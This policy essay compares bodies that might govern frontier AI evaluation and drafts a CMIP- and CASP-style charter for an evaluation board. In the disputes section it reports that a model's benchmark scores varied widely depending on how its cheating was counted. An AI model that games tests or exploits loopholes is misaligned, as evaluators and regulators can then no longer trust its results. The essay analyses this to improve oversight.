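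Unlike most other members, CAISI also has agreements to test companies' models before release. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. But the agreements are with one American agency and give no access to Kenya's institute or to the network as a whole.

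NIST also runs a wider group, the NIST AI Consortium, which grew to about 280 members under its earlier name. It has task groups on testing and on the science of evaluation, so its remit is close to what governing AI evaluation would require. Its record on openness is poor. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST planned to admit new members with relevant technical skills in the order they applied, which is quick but does nothing to balance companies against other members.

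### Bodies that developers pay for

MLCommons is an engineering consortium with more than 125 members. It is best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It has the clearest public rules of the candidates on who pays and who votes. The table shows the main terms in MLCommons' *Get Involved*. The fees may have risen since, because MLCommons had announced an increase from June 2025.

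| Type of member | Fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more staff | $90,000 a year, plus $90,000 on joining | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 staff | $18,000 a year, plus $18,000 on joining | Yes |
| University academic | None | Yes |
| Large nonprofit or government body | $90,000 a year, plus $90,000 on joining | No |
| Small nonprofit or government body | $18,000 a year, plus $18,000 on joining | No |

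Under these terms, a large government agency would pay the same fees as Google but have no vote. A nonprofit evaluator with 30 staff would pay $36,000 in its first year and $18,000 a year after that, also without a vote. Academics are the only voters who don't represent a company. These rules may suit a consortium that compares chips, where the main disputes are between manufacturers. They suit safety testing much less, because the people most likely to press for a harder test cannot vote.

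The board has a similar bias. MLCommons' *Leadership* lists ten board members, excluding advisers. Eight work for companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, Intel and Alibaba, and the other two are a Harvard professor and the head of MLPerf. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models most need testing, have no one on the board.

MLCommons has experience getting competitors to agree. In slides from its founding, it preferred "grudging consensus over 51/49 votes", much as CMIP's committees do. It has also moved into safety with AILuminate, a benchmark of chat systems' risks. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* credits AI companies, academics and civil society groups with developing the benchmark, and anyone may join the working group for free. But a chat benchmark does not cover what an AI agent does over several hours with tools and a network connection.

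MLCommons (2026) now plans to offer developers private benchmarks as a service, under an assurance programme built around AILuminate. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder to train models on them. However, the plan creates a conflict of interest, because the developers would be MLCommons's customers as well as its voters, and a customer that fails a test can switch to another provider.

The Frontier Model Forum is even closer to the developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The member companies fund it and supply its board, and only companies that build frontier models can join. It is a sensible place for them to exchange information about threats or draft common terms, but it would have little credibility with anyone else as a judge of disputes, because every vote belongs to a company that sells models.

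### Independent evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the small outside organisations that test frontier models. Most are nonprofits with their own boards, so developers do not appoint their staff or vote on their conclusions. METR has relied largely on donations. But none of them can examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, and the developer can attach conditions, as OpenAI did when it reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

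The main objection to letting evaluators govern the field by themselves is their weak position relative to developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, without uniform rules. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome result may lose access to the next model, and nobody can order the developer to restore it.

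In December 2025, METR, Transluce and several other evaluators announced the AI Evaluator Forum, along with a standard for the minimum access, transparency and independence that an outside evaluation needs. An association can make it harder for developers to choose the most lenient evaluator if its members all refuse the same terms, but developers can still hire firms that haven't joined.

Even if a committee made everyone run the same test, it could still learn little about how the models behave in ordinary use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results get less reliable as testers move from single models to systems and then to groups of interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

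### What the pledges of 2026 changed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. These evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee, which is more than any other arrangement offers outsiders. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models.

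The dispute since then has been about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

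Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over the full text but redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Such disclosure is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing. But the people who know most about a model's risks often need to describe how it works, which a company will call confidential.

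One safeguard under discussion would make evaluations harder to compare. To protect trade secrets, an evaluator embedded at one developer might have to stay away from the others for as long as the work lasts, so the same team could not run the same test at both Anthropic and OpenAI. CMIP avoids this problem by having every modelling centre follow the same written protocol. Separate embedded teams could also share a protocol, but neither pledge makes anyone responsible for writing it.

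How to fund evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, and will pay for it directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture looks like a poor choice by that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. This would remove the conflict of interest, but only nonprofits with enough donors could do it.

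In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators who depend on candid conversations with employees will find their work harder if employees are afraid to talk.

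On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extended the idea of outside review to more companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

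An auditor under the accord checks whether a company's own controls work as intended, which is useful but doesn't compare models. Two companies could both pass with different controls, and nobody would learn which model was more dangerous. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single way of testing. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If those meetings produce common tests, the signatories will themselves be the governing body, with no outside members.

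The US government may still add to these arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in mid-November that much testing still took place inside the companies.

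States can impose duties that the accord cannot, and both California and Illinois have considered audits. The law that California's governor signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but as signed it did not require them to hire any. An audit mandate goes further because companies cannot refuse the audit, but it does not by itself make results comparable. If auditors measure each company against its own framework, a developer with a vague framework may pass more easily than one with an exacting framework.

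### Panels that review the evidence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years, with no more than two from any one country or institution. Developers have no vote. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises research for governments and does not prescribe policy. It has no right to examine models and is unlikely to get one soon, because the United States, where most leading developers are based, opposes the panel.

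The International AI Safety Report has a similar purpose and a longer record. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a group of about 100 experts, and AISI provides the secretariat. Around 30 countries and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel. The writers decide what goes into the report, which is published in full. This has earned them some trust, but they review tests that other people ran and have no mandate to tell a developer which tests to run next.

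The UN panel and Bengio's writers resemble the IPCC much more than CMIP. The IPCC could discount the hottest models in 2021 because CMIP had already made every centre run the same experiments. The two AI bodies have no such matched results, so they have to draw conclusions from scores that different testers obtained with different harnesses. Expert judgement cannot make up for the missing comparisons.

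The European Union's scientific panel has stronger legal backing. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects experts to advise its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The experts must be independent of AI providers, and their declarations of interest are public, a rule that Pielke would like to see at CMIP. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission can then demand access to the model, appoint experts from the panel to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses.

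Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can compel a developer to give access to its model, which no other candidate body can do. The Act's scientific panel only advises the Commission. The Act also serves European purposes. A developer would comply in order to keep selling in the EU, even if it didn't accept the test as fair. An American or Chinese company might comply in Europe and publish whatever scores it liked at home.

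### Standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, which nominate experts and vote on drafts. Developers have no vote of their own, although their employees often sit on the national committees. Membership fees and sales of the standards help cover the costs. A standard usually takes about three years, by which time most benchmarks in use at the start would be useless for frontier models.

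ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI but, as MLCommons notes in its plans for the assurance programme, does not specify the measurements that would show whether a given model is acceptably safe. MLCommons is helping to write ISO/IEC 42003, a companion guide to implementing those requirements, and wants companies to use benchmarks throughout a system's life instead of only at the end.

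ISO and IEC would be better at setting standards for things that change slowly. A common format for reporting the harness, the number of attempts and the cost of a run could last for years, as CMIP's file standards have, but a list of required tests could not. Buyers and regulators already know how to cite an ISO standard in a contract or a rule, which gives companies a reason to comply even if they opposed the draft.

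### Has anyone proposed a CMIP for AI?

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to govern frontier AI evaluation on the model of CMIP or WCRP. Writers who compare climate and AI governance usually look to the IPCC, or to treaties such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They mostly ask how governments come to act on scientific evidence, and pay less attention to how rival laboratories agree on an experiment. Few people outside climate science have heard of the CMIP Panel.

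Astronomers who model the climates of planets around other stars deliberately copied CMIP when they set up CUISINES, a framework for comparing their models. *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* (2024) names CMIP and its project on past climates, PMIP, as the inspiration. It credits CMIP with helping modelling groups understand how their models perform and what they need to improve. CUISINES holds an annual workshop where teams report progress, propose new comparisons and adapt the standards. This small field borrowed CMIP's way of working without a UN sponsor or a large secretariat.

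Climate scientists have also applied model intercomparison to AI, but only to models that simulate weather and climate. They ran an AMIP-style experiment on these models covering 1979 to 2024 and published the results in CMIP's formats. As with earlier climate models, they could compare the output with the recorded climate.

These examples modestly support copying CMIP. They show that its basic arrangement, a common protocol that each group runs on its own model, works outside the institutions that invented it. However, a company about to sell shares or release a model, unlike a planetary scientist, may gain a great deal from hiding a bad result. A frontier AI version would have to check that developers ran the protocol honestly, and CMIP has never needed many procedures for that.

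### How the candidates compare

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Developers' vote | Access to models | What it publishes | Would developers accept a ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government network | Each government | Probably each government | None | Through individual members | Guidance, areas of agreement, open questions | Untested |
| MLCommons | Board comes from its own community | Mostly member companies | Yes, alongside academics | When developers submit to tests | Benchmarks and results | Likely among members |
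| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Only developers vote | Whatever members share | Reports and guidance | Likely among members |
| Independent evaluators | Their own boards | Donors and some clients | None | By each developer's permission | Reports, often after a confidentiality review | Case by case |
| Embedded evaluators and accord auditors | The developer chooses them | Often the developer | The developer sets the terms | Up to an employee's level | In dispute as of October 2026 | Only within the agreed terms |
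| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | UN and voluntary donors | None | None | Reports | Doubtful, given US opposition |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair and governments | Mainly the UK | None | None | The full report | It makes no rulings |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Fees and sales | Indirect | None | Finished standards | Often, if customers require it |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | EU | None | Through the Commission's legal powers | Members' interests | Compulsory in the EU once the Commission decides |

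The UN panel has the best appointment procedure because no company or single government controls the list. The EU panel has the best funding and secure access. Embedded evaluators may see more of a model than the EU's experts would, but only as long as the developer lets them. MLCommons comes closest to CMIP in giving competitors a vote alongside academics, though it would need to extend that vote to nonprofits and governments. The network of institutes has the best publishing practice because it records both what its members agreed and what they could not settle. Developers would most readily accept a ruling from the Frontier Model Forum because they would have written it themselves, which is a bad reason to accept it.

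No candidate passes on all six questions. Developers would willingly obey only the bodies they fund or control, and most independent bodies have to ask them for access. The EU is independent and can compel developers by law, but only for its own market. CMIP never had to choose between cooperation and independence, because public money pays for most of the modelling centres and for the people who compare their results.

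The government network is the best place to start. Its members do not sell models, at least one of them already tests systems before release, and developers come to its meetings. It could also commission work from METR or MLCommons without giving either the final decision. However, it lacks almost everything in a CMIP committee's terms of reference: a way to choose named individuals, a rule for deciding when consensus fails, a budget, and a procedure for adopting or withdrawing a test.

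## A draft charter for an AI evaluation body

The draft charter below supplies the rules that the government network lacks, most of them borrowed from other organisations. It is an illustration that no organisation has proposed or adopted, and some of its numbers are judgements that another drafter could reasonably change.

Besides CMIP, the charter draws on two bodies from other fields. CASP is a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, with independent judges. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) decides which carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their emissions, deserve a quality label. It has published detailed rules to stop people with a stake in a ruling from voting on it.

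### Three ways to govern a comparison

In CMIP, employees of the competing modelling centres design the experiments. They know what resources a run needs, and the centres have a reason to follow rules that their own staff helped write. This arrangement works partly because CMIP never names a winner and no centre loses customers over a bad result. AI developers use test scores to sell their models, so under the same system they could weaken a test that they all expected to fail.

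CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has held a round every two years since 1994. Competitors try to predict the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. A laboratory that has nearly finished determining a protein's shape gives the organisers the sequence. PDBj, a Japanese protein data bank, explains in a call for targets that the laboratory must then keep its data out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the modelling phase ends. Competitors cannot look up the answer or train on it, because nobody has published it.

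Anyone may enter CASP, and its 2024 round drew more than 100 research groups and 120,000 submitted models. For 2026, CASP's *Questions and Answers* sets usual deadlines of 72 hours for automatic servers and two weeks for human teams, and allows each team up to five structural models.

Independent assessors judge the results. Under CASP's policy, they cannot compete in the part of the contest they assess, and competitors must not contact them directly. The assessors start from the criteria of earlier rounds and may add their own. Where possible, they also score the results by the previous round's criteria, so readers can see how much changing the criteria affects the scores.

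*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reports that, as a further precaution, the assessors learned which team had made each prediction only after presenting their findings to each other and the organisers. Competitors still voted on CASP's policies at a meeting during each conference.

Blind testing wastes some tasks. In the round that Moult and colleagues describe, CASP obtained details of 102 structures. The organisers cancelled four because information got out early, and the assessors rejected three more for poor quality, which left 95.

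CASP has a steady supply of test problems because laboratories keep determining new protein structures for their own reasons. AI evaluators lack this advantage and have to write each new task and check the answer themselves. CASP also needs only the competitors' answers, whereas safety testers need to see what a model did to reach its answer.

Governments can force a company to give testers access to its model, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. But a government's power mostly ends at its border, and officials may want their own country's companies to score well.

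| | Self-government, as in CMIP | Independent assessors, as in CASP | Control by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tests | Employees of the competitors | Organisers, with competitors voting on policy | Officials |
| Who judges the results | Nobody within CMIP | Experts who do not compete in that category | Officials or experts they appoint |
| Main advantage | Competitors accept the rules | Competitors cannot prepare for the tasks | Legal access to models |
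| Main risk for AI testing | Developers block hard tests | New tasks run out | National interests influence the tests |

The charter uses independent assessors and unseen tasks because developers have so much at stake. Developers can vote on the rules because their staff know best how a harness or a computing limit affects a run, but they hold only a minority of the votes. Governments provide a host and most of the money.

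### Host, members and money

> Article 1. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science hosts the body. Governments may not instruct its board or change its rulings.

MLCommons would be a more practical host in some ways, because it already has engineers and working benchmarks, but the largest developers are its paying members. A new nonprofit would have no such ties and could choose its own rules, but it would start without money or standing with the companies. The network has the best claim to neutrality between developers, provided that its governments do not interfere with the board.

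> Article 2. The board has 15 voting members, who serve as individuals for three years and may serve a second term. Five groups each supply three members: AI developers, government institutes, independent evaluators, universities, and organisations that rely on test results, such as hospitals and banks. No two members may have the same employer.

The charter gives developers a few votes and limits when they can use them. Giving them seats without votes, as WCRP does with ex-officio members (people who sit on a committee because of another post they hold), would end any worry about developers voting as a bloc. But a company that can vote has more reason to argue its case in the meeting and accept the result.

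> Article 3. Governments pay at least three-quarters of the budget. Participating developers pay the rest through a levy, two years in advance. No payment gives the payer a seat, a vote or early access to a test.

A body that charged developers for each test would need less public money, but it would depend on customers who could go elsewhere after a bad result. Charitable donations are another possibility, though donors can lose interest. ICVCM accepts money from governments, companies and foundations. Its *Modalities and Procedures for the Integrity Council* (2026) gives funders no powers beyond those in their funding agreements, such as the right to timely reports on the money. Article 3 adds a limit on the share of funding that comes from developers, so that the body could survive without their money.

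### How many votes developers can have

A two-thirds majority is a reasonable compromise between a simple majority and unanimity. A simple majority would be the quickest way to decide, but on a board of 15 it would let eight members impose a test that the other seven thought unsound. Unanimity would give every developer a veto. WIP's 2024 terms of reference combine a two-thirds majority with a 75% quorum, which on a board of 15 would be 12 members (11.25 rounded up).

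The table shows what happens if developers' employees vote together against a proposal that everyone else present supports.

| Members present | Votes needed | Votes in favour if five oppose | Votes in favour if four oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 7, fails | 8, passes |
| 13 | 9 | 8, fails | 9, passes |
| 14 | 10 | 9, fails | 10, passes |
| 15 | 10 | 10, passes | 11, passes |

When everyone present votes, a proposal passes if no more than a third of them oppose it. Five developer employees can therefore block a decision when 12 to 14 members attend, but not at a full meeting. Four can never block one, because even when only 12 members attend, four is exactly a third.

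That would allow developers four seats, but the quorum of 12 means they should have only three. Four developers could block any decision by staying away, because the 11 remaining members would be too few to vote. If three stayed away, the remaining 12 could still vote.

Even with developers capped at three seats, the board can reach a quorum without them only if all 12 other members attend. If one of those members is also absent, the board is again one short. The charter therefore counts the quorum only among those 12 and requires nine of them, which is still 75%, so the developers cannot block a vote by staying away.

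Each of the other groups has three seats because of the same arithmetic. If one group stays away, nine of the 12 are left, enough for a quorum. If the group attends a meeting of nine and votes against a proposal, the other six can still pass it.

Developers keep some influence under these rules. To block a proposal, they need two allies at a meeting of 12 and three at a full meeting. An evaluator that wants access to a developer's next model might side with them. A cap on seats does not prevent that, so the charter also needs recusal rules, under which members stand aside from decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

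### When members must stand aside

ICVCM's board has up to 22 members, three of whom come from companies in the carbon market. Those three may vote on general policy but not on whether to approve a crediting programme or a category of credits, because ICVCM's *Integrity Council Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026) treats them as having a conflict in every such case. The board therefore doesn't have to debate each company's exact interest.

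An independent member must not have worked for a for-profit company in the carbon market, or had a material financial relationship with one, in the two years before joining. Every year, members declare their interests and those of close relatives, including investments in the market. Employed members must also supply a letter from their employer confirming that it does not instruct them how to vote. If ICVCM's governance committee finds a conflict, the member has a week to challenge the finding, and the board's chair makes the final decision.

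At a meeting in January, only independent members who had declared no conflict by the deadline received links to vote (ICVCM, 2026). Market members could speak when the chair asked them for general information, but were not to try to influence the decision. At the next meeting, one market member left before an item on which she had a conflict and did not return (ICVCM, *Summary Report Governing Board meeting 48*, 2026).

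At ICVCM, a member who stands aside because of a conflict still counts towards the quorum but does not count when the chair works out two-thirds of the votes. Conflicts therefore cannot leave a meeting without a quorum, which WIP's terms did not rule out. But very few people might decide an item. ICVCM postpones an item only if a majority of those present have a conflict, so if 12 members of a 15-member board attended and six stood aside, the vote would go ahead and four people could pass a ruling.

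The charter requires at least eight members to vote on each ruling, so every ruling needs at least six votes in favour. But when only eight members vote, any three voting together can block a ruling.

> Article 4. The board seeks consensus. If it cannot reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. A quorum is nine of the 12 members from outside the developers, and at least eight members must vote. Developers' employees may vote on general rules and on the choice of new core tests, but they stand aside from decisions about existing tests, scores, audits and disputes. Any other member stands aside if they or a close relative own shares in an affected developer, or have worked for it or taken money from it in the past two years. The board publishes all declared interests and updates them within a month of any change.

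Article 4 needs the deadline for updates because people change jobs quickly. CASP's 2026 list of scientific advisers gives John Jumper's employer as Google DeepMind. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* reports that he announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. If an AI evaluation board's list were that out of date, the wrong person could vote.

ICVCM has shown that a body with industry members can refuse the industry's products. Eco-Business' *ICVCM approves another carbon credit standard, mangrove restoration rules as high integrity* reports that the board had found 25 methodologies below its requirements since 2024. ICVCM had approved nine programmes and 38 methodologies when it published *CCP Rule Architecture* (2026).

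Even after some members recuse themselves, the remaining voters can still make the wrong decision. Oeko-Institut, a German research institute and founding member of ICVCM, withdrew in September 2024 because it feared ICVCM would approve credits that did not meet ICVCM's own criteria. That November, ICVCM approved three methodologies for avoided-deforestation credits. In Oeko-Institut's *Statement on the withdrawal from the ICVCM expert panel*, Lambert Schneider, a former co-chair of the panel, says none of the three meets the requirements. A separate rating initiative concluded one of them probably overstates emission cuts by more than 30%. If an AI evaluation board overruled its technical experts in this way, readers would need to see the experts' objections.

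### Tests, disputes and publication

> Article 5. The board chooses up to five core tests. Each test expires after six months unless the board renews it with new tasks. Independent testers run every model in a common harness. When the scoring rules change, the testers report results under both the old and new rules for one edition.

A permanent set of tests would give researchers a longer record, as CMIP's DECK does. But AI tests stop being useful much sooner, and CASP is a better guide to replacing them. Its organisers designed the 2026 round around problems on which deep learning still did poorly, such as how antibodies bind to their targets. The limit of five tests is arbitrary, but once the board reaches it, it must drop an old test to add a new one, which CMIP has never had to do.

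The charter has outside testers run the core tests because developers could otherwise help their models during testing. CASP handles a similar problem by putting automatic servers and human experts in separate tracks. The testers should also hide the models' names from anyone who grades answers by hand, although a model's writing style may still identify it.

> Article 6. Anyone may register a specialist test. Its makers must state publicly who paid for it, who owns it, who has seen the tasks or answers, and which models and harnesses they have tried on it. A developer that has seen hidden tasks receives no ranked score on them.

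The board could instead approve specialist tests one by one, as CMIP once did with its specialised projects. That would catch some bad designs, but 15 part-time members would have to rule on every new test in a field that changes monthly. Registration is quicker, and the disclosures give users the facts they need to reject a test themselves. A maker that refused to disclose those facts could still publish its test but could not call it registered.

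> Article 7. Anyone may challenge a core test, a score on it, or a registered maker's disclosures. Three assessors with no ties to the parties rule within 30 days and give written reasons. The board may suspend a faulty test immediately.

Outside assessors would decide disputes about a benchmark, because its owner has a reputation to protect and the full board might have to judge a test it had chosen itself. The drawback is that the owner would decide faster and often knows the test best. *Terms of reference for the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market* bars employees of crediting programmes, project developers, and credit buyers and brokers from ICVCM's expert panel. The charter would likewise keep AI developers' employees off dispute panels.

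> Article 8. The board publishes every decision, with vote totals, reasons, minority opinions and the names of members who stood aside. It may withhold secret tasks, trade secrets and dangerous details, but must state what kind of material it withheld. Developers may ask it to remove confidential information but may not block a conclusion.

CMIP's log of outcomes is easier to maintain but gives a losing party little information. ICVCM agreed in July 2025 to publish a report of every board meeting, according to its *The Governing Board*. The January 2026 report sets out the recommendation behind each approval but gives no vote totals. ICVCM's expert panel has a useful rule that its co-chairs must report the majority and minority views, with the reasons for each, when the panel cannot reach consensus.

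The charter calls for publishing vote totals without names. Publishing each member's vote would make the board more accountable, but an evaluator might then fear losing access to a developer's models.

### Three disputes under the charter

The argument over ARC-AGI-3 is the easiest to settle. If ARC-AGI-3 were a core test, Article 5 would put GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score from the standard harness first. The testers could publish the 99.9% score from OpenAI's preferred set-up beside it, with a label.

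OpenAI could challenge the standard harness under Article 7, much as it objected in July. Three outside assessors would decide whether the disputed setting was a fair common condition or a fault in the test. If they found a fault and the board had to vote on a suspension, all three developer members would stand aside, because OpenAI's rivals would gain as much from a low score as OpenAI would from a high one.

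Under the charter, a company could still advertise 99.9%, and customers might see only that higher number, though the official result would be easy to find.

The board should decide how to score cheating before testing begins, when it can't yet know which rule will favour which company. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times its lowest, and the estimates differed only in how they counted cheating. The board could follow METR's standard rule and count cheating as failure in the main result, while requiring testers to publish the other estimates and the cheating rate. A developer that disliked the outcome could propose a different rule, but only for the next edition.

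The assessors could also ask testers to close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks to find out whether the model can do the work without the loopholes. A government worried about a dangerous model might still plan around one of the higher estimates.

Article 6 would have required Epoch AI to disclose OpenAI's funding, ownership and access when it registered FrontierMath. OpenAI would have received no ranked score, even on the 50 problems with withheld solutions, because it was going to see the questions.

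This is harsh on a company that paid for a useful test. OpenAI might have refused to fund FrontierMath on these terms, and other developers would then have lost it too. The levy in Article 3 could pay for some such tests without any contributor seeing the tasks. It may not raise enough for all of them, so the charter would probably lead to fewer developer-funded tests but more trustworthy scores.

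### Objections to the charter

The pool of experts is small, and many of them have a financial stake in the companies they would judge, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. A researcher who left three years ago would satisfy a two-year rule on employment but might still profit if the company did well. Article 4 therefore treats shares as a conflict however long ago the member acquired them. The board would need an exception for broad index funds, since many people with a pension own a little of Microsoft or Google's parent company. Free computing time that a developer gives to a member's university laboratory should count as money from that developer.

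Rules this strict will exclude some of the best-qualified people. If all 12 members from outside the developers attend, four can stand aside and leave the minimum of eight. A fifth conflict would postpone the ruling. Delays are most likely in disputes about the largest developers, which have employed or funded the most experts. The board could appoint substitutes in advance, but even then it could not promise a quick decision in every case.

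Competition law is a further limit. Companies in the United States and the European Union can generally write voluntary technical standards together, but they may not use the process to fix prices or shut out a rival. In one US case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members, and the meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers' conduct was not immune from antitrust law.

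The cap on developer seats makes this kind of takeover much harder. The board should also forbid talk of prices, launch dates and unreleased products at its meetings, and have a competition lawyer attend. An agreement among rivals to hold back every model that failed a core test might be good for safety, but it would probably need a new law or approval from competition authorities. The charter therefore leaves release decisions to each company and its regulators.

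Secret tasks are harder to reconcile with a public log. In CASP the secrecy usually ends with the contest, when laboratories release their structures and anyone can check the results, though PDBj notes that a laboratory may keep its data confidential even after the assessment. An AI evaluation board could publish most tasks when a test expires, so outsiders would wait at most six months to look for mistakes.

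In the meantime, the board could publish a digital fingerprint of the task file, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone changed a task after the test began, the code would no longer match. But a matching code wouldn't show that the answers are correct, so independent auditors would have to check the tasks in private first, and other readers would have to trust the auditors.

Some findings would be dangerous to publish. If a model gave testers a working method for making a biological weapon, publishing the full record would help anyone who wanted to make one. The testers should immediately inform the developer and the government institutes of at least two countries. The public log could give the date, the type of danger and whether the developer had fixed it, though outsiders could not verify the entry. A government might also want to keep a newly found software weakness secret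 so that its spies could use it. A body hosted by governments would find it hard to stop that, and the charter does not solve this problem.

Developers could also leave. The board would still have a quorum without them and would keep at least three-quarters of its budget. Its testers could usually buy access to released models as ordinary customers, unless the company's terms of use forbade it, but they would lose access to unreleased models, where an early warning is most valuable. A small developer might stay because customers wanted an official score. The company with the most popular model would have less to lose, and if it left after a bad result, only a government or its largest customers could put real pressure on it to return.
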